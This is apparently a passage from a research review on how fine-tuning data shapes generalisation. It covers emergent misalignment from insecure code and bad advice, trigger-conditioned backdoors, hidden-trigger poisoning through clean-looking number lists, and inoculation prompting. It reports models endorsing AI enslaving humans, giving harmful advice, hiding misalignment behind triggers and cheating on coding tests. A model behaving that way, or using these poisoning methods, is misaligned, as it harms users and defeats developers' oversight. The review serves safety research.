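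*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies why random variety can fail. Training normally maximises the average reward over all levels. Suppose one level in 1,000 distinguishes the coin from the right-hand end, and an agent that always goes right loses 10 points there compared with the best policy. Its average loss is only 0.01 points per level, so training may get close to the best average without ever removing it. The agent's regret in that level is 10, so a method that selects levels with high regret will keep returning to it. The paper proves that an agent can still misgeneralise in this way if it nearly maximises the average reward, but not if it nearly minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world games, training on random levels produced misgeneralisation. Existing methods that choose levels by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find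 the policy required by the theory.

### The same data with different random seeds

Researchers can train many models on one ordinary dataset instead of building an ambiguous one. They change only the random seed between runs, then test whether the models differ on examples where the rules give different answers.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. Accuracy on held-out examples was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested whether the models had learned a shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. A model that uses this shortcut will conclude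 from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Some models had therefore learned the shortcut completely, and even the best had only partly learned the role of word order.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. The models that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them. Because gradient descent takes small steps, a run that has settled in one basin is unlikely to cross into the other.

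D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation among 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger pretrained model did better overall, but its results still varied. Across 30 fine-tuning runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

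They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave 100 models. On a task that involved working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy was almost unrelated to this reliance, with a rank correlation of 0.08, so choosing the most accurate model wouldn't be a way to find the least stereotyped one. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble each other, much as Eisenstein and colleagues later found for reward models.

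Some differences in score between runs come from the choice of test questions and not from the models. Two equally good models can get different scores on a few hundred questions because they fail on different ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates the size of this effect using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over all the examples the test set could have contained. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from differences between the trained models.

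D'Amour's team checked for such noise in a test of ten classifiers of skin conditions, whose accuracy on several skin types varied. They shuffled the skin-type labels and measured how often this produced at least as much variation. For one skin type it did so 29% of the time, so chance could easily explain the variation, but for another it did so only 3% of the time. The range in the BERT experiment, from 0% to 66%, is far too wide to be an accident of the test questions.

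Changing the seed would not have exposed the problem in CoinRun, because agents trained with different seeds all made the same mistake.

### Repetitions on newer language models

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, repeated the two-rule test by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Each of their 200 training examples contained two numbers and an answer. The first number was always 2 less than the answer and the second was always 2 more, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example. For a test pair such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The fine-tuned model followed the first rule on 65.3% of test pairs and the second on 34.7%, so the rule it used varied with the input.

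They then added a sentence to every training prompt telling the model which number to use, and left it out of the test. This barely worked: when the sentence named the first number, the model followed the matching rule 54.2% of the time, less often than with no sentence at all. When it named the second number, the model followed the matching rule 51.6% of the time, up from 34.7% with no sentence. One plausible reason is that the model could already predict the answers from the numbers, so it had little need to learn what the sentence meant during training.

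Gao's team got much better results by training the model to give the right answer after the correct sentence and training it away from that answer after a sentence naming the wrong number. Accuracy with neither sentence in the prompt rose to between 96.3% and 100%. The 200 examples hadn't changed, so the extra information came entirely from the two sentences.

Their second experiment was closer to a real use. The model had to diagnose patients from written case histories, some of which included an early suggestion of a diagnosis. In training, that suggestion was right 70% of the time. After plain fine-tuning, accuracy was 65.8% on cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. Part of that drop may be due to deference the model had before fine-tuning.

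Recent seed studies mostly measure behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning, without a pair of competing rules. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning each model five times on the same data with the same settings, varying the seed. Every run made the models substantially more harmful, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 in one run and 0.82 in another. Randomness in generating the answers probably added to this spread.

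Comparisons across many random seeds are uncommon. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models, and uses three seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed. Three seeds can easily miss a less common outcome. If a quarter of all runs would result in the wrong rule, the chance that three runs all result in the right one is 0.75³, or 42%, and the chance that ten do is about 6%.

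The starting model can matter as well as the seed. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how models handle requirements that a prompt leaves out, using 60 of them across three tasks. The models often guessed the requirements correctly, but not consistently, and a model update was more likely to worsen their behaviour on unstated requirements than on stated ones. Fine-tuning on underspecified data relies on the same kind of guess, so a dataset that worked with one base model may fail with its successor.

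### Measuring a preference among many functions

A test with two rules gives only one percentage for each pair of rules. Akata and colleagues tried to describe a model's bias more fully in experiments with Qwen3 models and numerical functions. They scored the models' guesses with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each process assumes a certain smoothness and, given the points so far, assigns a probability to every possible next value. Of the processes tested, the one that gives a model's guesses the highest probability best describes that model's bias.

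With one input variable, that process was the roughest available, but the method is biased towards rough functions. Akata's team confirmed this bias by applying the method to a learner they had built to assume smooth functions, and the result again indicated a preference for rough ones.

With three or four input variables, the smoothest process fitted the guesses best even without correcting for the method's error. That error can't explain this, because it biases the results in the opposite direction. But every process fitted much worse than with one variable, so even the smoothest described the guesses poorly.

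Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on smooth functions both shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's guesses towards smoothness and reduced its errors on new functions of the same kind. On rough functions, supervised fine-tuning tended to make the guesses fit the processes worse, whereas reinforcement learning improved the fit about as much as it did on smooth functions. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have biased the model towards smoothness even where the points indicated roughness.

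### When a third rule fits

All of these tests compare rules that a researcher thought of in advance. Si and colleagues list their hand-picked properties as a limitation, and using only two labels makes this limitation worse, because every answer counts as following one rule or the other. Suppose a model labelled reviews by whether they mention a price, and mentioning a price was unrelated to both sentiment and length in the test. The model would agree with each rule about half the time, as would a model that guessed or had no preference. On online comments, both GPT-3 models followed the toxicity rule about 46% of the time on average. This could reflect a weak preference, a third rule, or a failure to detect the properties at all.

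Tests with more possible answers can expose a third rule. In the number task from Gao and colleagues, averaging the two numbers also gives the correct answer in every training example. For 17 and 5, the average is 11, which neither of the other two rules gives. Answers matching those two rules made up 100% of the model's answers, so it never used the average. The first number was always in Chinese numerals and the second always in English words, so "use the first number" and "use the Chinese number" fit both the training examples and the test equally well. Only a test with the languages swapped could distinguish them.

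Langosco and colleagues ran a follow-up test to find out whether a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of a level is going right or going to the wall where the coin used to be. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 trials in which an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. The agents also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was there. The component that chose actions had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

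## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Training data can also leave open how widely a behaviour should apply. Suppose that in every example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that has a security hole. The rules "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "be an assistant that harms its users" both fit these examples. If a user then writes only that they feel bored, an assistant following the first rule might suggest a film, while one following the second might suggest something dangerous.

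### Insecure code, requested and unrequested

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of this kind. The requests didn't mention security, and the replies contained only code, with no comment on the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent or illegal advice. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley's team first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in February 2025.

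One control kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that users asked for vulnerabilities, for example for educational purposes. Training on this data didn't produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the replies matters, as well as their content. In terms of the persona mixture described earlier, suppose a malicious assistant would slip a flaw into half of its code and a careful one into 2%. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 25. When a user asks for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so the odds stay the same. Inoculation prompting is a training method based on the same idea.

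A less reassuring possible explanation for the control result is that the model learned to be harmful only when someone asks for vulnerable code, which none of the test questions did. Betley's team showed that fine-tuning can produce this kind of conditional behaviour by training models that were misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some attempted remedies merely hid the misalignment, which still appeared when the prompt contained such a trigger.

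Two other controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so training on code isn't enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they didn't volunteer harmful answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models did volunteer such answers, yet they usually refused openly harmful requests.

The learned behaviour extended beyond the training task, but it also depended on how closely a question's format matched the training data. Betley's team told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then fine-tuned another copy on 14,927 of these sequences with the instruction removed. Many contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned copy gave misaligned answers most often when the question had the same layout as the training prompts. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more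 misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python strings, which are closer to the code they were trained on.

### Bad advice and smaller models

Models trained on insecure code often give incoherent answers to ordinary questions, which makes it hard to tell malice from confusion. In *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect also appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and even when training used only a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. LoRA trains a small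 addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed, and rank 1 is the smallest such addition.

Wang's team at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

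They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The reward was only a number, so o3-mini had no wrong answers from another model to imitate. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy".

A small proportion of bad data isn't always enough to cause misalignment. In datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. These thresholds apply to the mixtures the team tried, and the team notes that researchers studying data poisoning had already changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data.

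### Features that act like characters

Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o's activations using a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the model was trained on wrong answers, then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers. They kept the ten with the strongest effects.

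The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its rise in activity also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in this comparison. In fine-tuning on insecure code or bad health advice, the feature was already more active when only 5% of the dataset was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

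OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other feature's in misaligned models. Restoring that activity brought the models' misalignment score below 1%.

These interventions are good evidence that pretraining supplies part of the broad behaviour, since the features come from pretraining text and changing them changes the answers. They don't show that one evil character explains everything, because several of the ten features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice, and the mix of features depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate.

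The broad behaviour is also easy to reverse. Wang's team trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice ended up writing insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had mainly suppressed the broad behaviour and left more of the narrow one.

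### Lower training loss and more misalignment

The narrow rule fits the data as well as the broad one, so one might expect some training runs to learn the narrow rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for such runs by fine-tuning two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on insecure code, several kinds of bad advice and chemistry answers written by people.

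In most combinations of model and dataset, broad misalignment grew roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training replies. This makes it harder to show that one dataset is more harmful than another, because if two teams use different learning rates, the model that behaves worse may just have learned its data more thoroughly.

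Zhang's team then varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of gradient descent steps throughout training. They tried five kinds of schedule on one Qwen model, using the risky financial advice. A run that had found the narrow rule would combine a low training loss with good answers elsewhere, so they looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss also scored better. In tests with at least 200 questions, the lower-loss run scored at most about 4 points higher out of 100. With only 24 questions, the gap reached nearly 19 points, but it shrank as the team added questions, so most of it was probably noise.

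None of the schedules produced an equally good fit with meaningfully better behaviour. This agrees with Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), who, according to Zhang's team, found the broad solution easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. But the search covered only one model and one dataset, and a schedule changes only the size of the training steps. There could still be a narrow solution that training reaches only with different examples or an added penalty.

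Zhang and colleagues next investigated why a fine-tuned model answers some questions much worse than others. For each evaluation question, they recorded the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning and projected them onto 150 random directions. They then used a linear model to predict from these 150 numbers how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. It explained about 20 to 50% of the variance between questions, whether the activations came from the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model. Using the activations reduced the typical error from about 24 to 27 points to about 16 to 21 points.

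This result concerns differences between questions put to the same model, and it can't be used to predict which model or dataset will turn out worst. The activations may also partly measure subject matter, because they represent a question's topic, and a question about medication offers more chances for a harmful answer than one about holiday reading. The training data matter too, because the same starting model had different weak spots after training on different datasets.

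### Data with nothing harmful in them

Every example in the insecure-code dataset has something wrong with it, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data that a company might reasonably choose. One dataset contained answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose from a free-market point of view, and another contained answers to the same questions from a left-wing point of view. The instructions for generating the answers prohibited any mention of parties or politicians. The researchers checked that the answers were factually defensible, and the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation for fine-tuning.

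A developer who used the first dataset would want a model with free-market views on economics. The data fits both "give free-market answers about economics" and "be a right-wing commentator". After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4.1 shifted to the right on most of the other subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment. The left-leaning data shifted it to the left. Its answers on everyday subjects such as holiday plans also shifted, but less. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation. When they put five training examples in the original model's prompt instead, its answers moved in the same direction but much less.

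They then asked leading questions designed to draw out extreme views, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Extremity on hard-right questions | Extremity on hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The model trained on right-leaning economics became more extreme on both sets of questions, by about the same amount. Inferring a right-wing identity would not explain why it became more extreme on the hard-left questions. Part of the change may be a general readiness to argue for whatever position a leading question suggests, which training on confident, one-sided answers could easily teach. The shifts on ordinary subjects are better evidence of ideology, since they went in opposite directions for the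 two datasets.

The tone of the training data had its own effect. One set of food-safety answers was factually accurate but written in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. After the model was trained on these answers, its score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A developer who checked the answers only for factual accuracy would have had no reason to reject them.

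### Rewarding good conduct in one field

Broad generalisation can also help developers. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to produce it deliberately. The researchers wrote scenarios that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these scenarios and compared the resulting model with one trained on the ordinary mix using the same amount of computation.

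The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. In a stricter test, where the 5% contained only conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, on programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score on misalignment questions based on Betley's rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, which could be due to chance.

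As in the educational control, the team kept the conversations the same and changed what the training rewarded. When they rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. When they rewarded the beneficial traits, seven did. Training on conversations about difficult situations was therefore not enough by itself to change the model's behaviour.

Some of the gain comes from the new model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. For everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But on prompts that neither model refused, the new model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations.

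Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, as in the work on emergent misalignment. The table shows how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Fall in a model without the reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| General health questions | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
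| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, but the harm spread much less in the one with beneficial-trait training. The starting model therefore affected whether a model learned the narrow rule or the broad one from the bad advice. The comparison model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

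### Character, forgetting or overlap

The persona account explains these results as the model inferring what sort of assistant would write the training replies. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. If so, the model would return to habits from pretraining, regardless of what character the examples suggest.

Forgetting probably contributes to the misalignment. Zhang's team fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some, though good chemistry answers don't obviously imply a bad character. On the team's larger question sets, the fine-tuned models' scores also correlated modestly (about 0.3) with the pretrained model's scores.

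However, forgetting safety training can't be the whole explanation. Betley's team found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training to forget, although they had to put the questions inside a web-programming task to get usable answers. Wang's team compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Supervised training on wrong answers misaligned both about equally. Under reinforcement learning, the version without safety training became more misaligned, so safety training seems to offer some protection in that case.

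Zhang's individual scores support the same conclusion. If fine-tuning on insecure code only undid the training that followed pretraining, the resulting model's scores should fall between those of the instruction-tuned and pretrained models. When the user said they were bored, the instruction-tuned model scored 100 for harmlessness and the pretrained model scored 97, but the model trained on insecure code scored 83, lower than either.

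A third account is that fine-tuning changes the response to one kind of prompt and also to any prompt that the model represents similarly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They took 822 real chat prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to receive more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 was calculated over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best layer for each model, so the correlation would be weaker for single prompts.

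The effect of changing the format also supports this account. Li's team rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as requests for advice. This kept the content but cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in the model's activations, which fine-tuning moved in much the same directions for evaluation questions as for training prompts. The movements were more similar when the two sets of activations had overlapped before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the final layer, it explained only 26%.

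Li and colleagues argue that such results rule out a general evil persona. When they simply told models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the insecure-code data. The direction in activation space that marks misaligned answers also differed between datasets. For one Olmo model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

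This is strong evidence against a single character that takes over on every prompt. It is weaker evidence against the persona mixture, in which the weight on each character can vary with the prompt. A model might become most like a malicious programmer on questions that resemble programming, and its answers would then get worse as prompts got closer to the training data, as Li's team observed. Wang's team had also found that training on insecure code led to a different pattern of behaviour from training on bad advice. The overlap account predicts where a learned behaviour will appear, but explaining why flawed code leads to talk of enslaving humans, and not just to more flawed code, also requires part of the character account.

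### Doubts about the measurements

Much of this literature measures misalignment by asking a model a few dozen questions, sometimes only eight, and reporting the share of answers that a language model judges to be misaligned. Domingues and colleagues summarise two criticisms of this measure. Dickson (2025) found that the rate depends heavily on the format of the response. Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that it varies with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that it doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability.

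Domingues and colleagues responded with a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The control models' behaviour hardly changed, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect.

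They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 points worse on capability tests. The comparison showed no clear relation between the shift and model size, whereas Turner's team had found that larger models were usually more susceptible.

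Results on the usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were a poor guide to what had changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions. Discrimination had nevertheless shifted by 0.18, which a developer who used only the eight questions would have missed.

The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, and Gemma's behaviours barely changed except for deception. Newer models may be more resistant, but the LoRA set-up adapted the attention weights in only 16 of the Qwen model's 64 layers, which may have limited what it could learn. Every model also had the same learning rate and only one training run per dataset. Zhang found that misalignment grows as training loss falls, so some of the differences between models may come from how thoroughly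 each one learned the data.

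## Adding contrasting examples or training prompts to change what is learned

Developers who know that two objectives fit their data can add contrasting examples that fit only one. A few are sometimes enough, as they were for the CoinRun agents and for Warstadt's model with the most pretraining. But Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways of using a limited amount of data showing the behavior a developer wants to keep, and found that merely adding it to the training mix didn't prevent misalignment. An added example also changes what a model learns from the existing examples, sometimes in unwanted ways.

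### Clean examples that strengthen a hidden association

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy on these lists. Such lists can pass a trait from a teacher model to a student that started from the same weights, an effect called subliminal learning, but this student never answered in German.

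The team then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. The new student answered everyday questions in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 marked lists alone for the same number of steps still produced 0% German answers. Training on 100,000 marked lists without clean ones produced at most 4.0%.

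The marked lists combine the name Michael with the task of continuing a list, so a student can attribute the teacher's faint German tendency to either one. The clean lists serve as contrast examples. They show the task without the name or the tendency, which makes the name the better explanation. When Clarke's team removed the names from every example, the rate was 0% in all nine versions.

The same pattern appeared in two experiments that didn't involve subliminal learning. One used the archaic bird names that had led a larger model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The other used a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

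| Marked examples | Clean examples added | Behaviour tested | Marked examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists for Michael | 100,000 lists for other users | Answers Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 archaic bird names given to Michael | 20,000 current bird names given to James or Alice | Answers Michael as a nineteenth-century person would | 8.1% | 71.9% |
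| 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | 9,000 digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, labelled correctly | Labels a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird-name percentages are probably too high. A language model judged the answers, and when a person checked 220 it had counted as nineteenth-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others contained stray archaic fragments, though these also appeared only in answers to Michael. The digit result is clearer, because the label is either 7 or not and every run had the same number of training steps. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead gave 6.2%, so dataset size isn't the cause.

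Clean data has this effect only if it resembles the marked data. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the rate of German answers was 0%. In a smaller version of the experiment, the rate was 33.6% when all the clean data was lists. Replacing half of those lists with instruction data cut the rate to 28.4% if the original model had written the answers, and to 10.4% if the answers came with the instruction dataset. In the bird experiment, modern names for the same species provided the strongest contrast, and general instruction data had no effect.

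### A regression that accounts for most of this

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, a method that fits the data while penalising large coefficients. Let the trait have strength 1 in each marked example, and let t and m be the parts of it that the student attributes to the task and to the marker name. With n_p marked and n_c clean examples, the student minimises

n_p(1 − t − m)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·m².

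The first term is the error on the marked examples, and the second is the error on the clean ones, which contain the task but should show no trait. The number q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are the penalty, which keeps the student close to the original model. The penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples that show the task without the trait and *c* examples that show the name without it. Clarke's team assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than a name. Attributing the trait to the task therefore takes a smaller change, so *a* is much smaller than *c*, another instance of the minimum-norm bias.

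Setting the derivatives with respect to m and t to zero gives

n_p(1 − t − m) = c·m = (a + q·n_c)·t.

The part of the trait that the student fails to learn is therefore c/n_p times m, and the part attributed to the task is c/(a + q·n_c) times m. These two parts and m itself must add up to 1, so

m = L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the task, so L is the share of the trait that the student is expected to show there. Clean examples raise L by shrinking the last term, which is the task's share relative to the name's. The table uses the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 marked examples and q = 1.

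| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the name (L) | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

The similarity between 0.76 and the observed 72.0% means little, because L measures the strength of a tendency, not a percentage of answers, and the team chose the constants for illustration. How L changes with the number of examples is more informative. If q is 0, the number of clean examples drops out of the formula and L stays at 0.03, which matches the failure of general instruction data. L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however many clean examples there are, so a handful of marked examples should never be enough, which agrees with the experimental results.

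Measurements of two students' activations also agree with this account. Clarke's team compared the shift caused by fine-tuning with the shift caused by an instruction to speak German. In a student trained only on marked lists, fine-tuning moved activations 14% as far in the German direction as the instruction did on prompts that mentioned Michael, and 7% as far on other prompts. In a student trained on the mixture, it moved them 82% as far on prompts that mentioned Michael. The first student had learned a general tendency toward German that was too weak to show in its answers.

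The regression also fails in two other cases. It predicts that without clean data, L stays below a/(a + c), or about 0.03, however many marked examples there are. But a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 marked lists alone. The regression also implies that more data of both kinds should strengthen the effect. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the rate was 70% with 4,743 marked and 95,257 clean examples, and only 26% with 150,000 of each.

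The regression also leaves out the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. At its best, Gemma answered Michael in German in 88% to 98% of cases when trained with AdamW, the usual choice for language models, but never when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. On the bird names, plain gradient descent gave a persona rate of 8.8% with the name Michael and 10.1% without it, so the student had learned a little of the trait but hadn't tied it to the name.

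AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which may explain part of the difference. In the earlier example with features of size 3 and 1, plain gradient descent left the smaller feature with 10% of the output. If both weights moved equally fast, as they roughly would under AdamW, the smaller feature's share would be 25%. A weak feature such as a name would gain influence in the same way. But Clarke and colleagues can't rule out that they trained the models with plain gradient descent for too short a time.

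### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

When developers can't obtain contrast examples, or every available example shows a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together, they can use inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts but not the answers. Each training prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, and developers leave that instruction out when the model is in use.

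Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, the model answered in Spanish without them. The answers were identical in all three datasets, so the added instruction determined which feature the model carried over to new prompts.

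They then used one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One consisted of insecure code, one of answers that exploit the grading rule, and one of odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

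Wichers and colleagues applied the method to four datasets that each taught a useful skill. One contained Python solutions written to pass only the visible test. Training on these with two of the four inoculation prompts produced a model that solved more problems correctly than before training, presumably because the bad solutions still taught Python syntax and how to follow instructions. In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned the ambiance all had high scores and the rest had low ones. An instruction describing this pattern recovered most of the accuracy that a model otherwise lost when the pattern was reversed.

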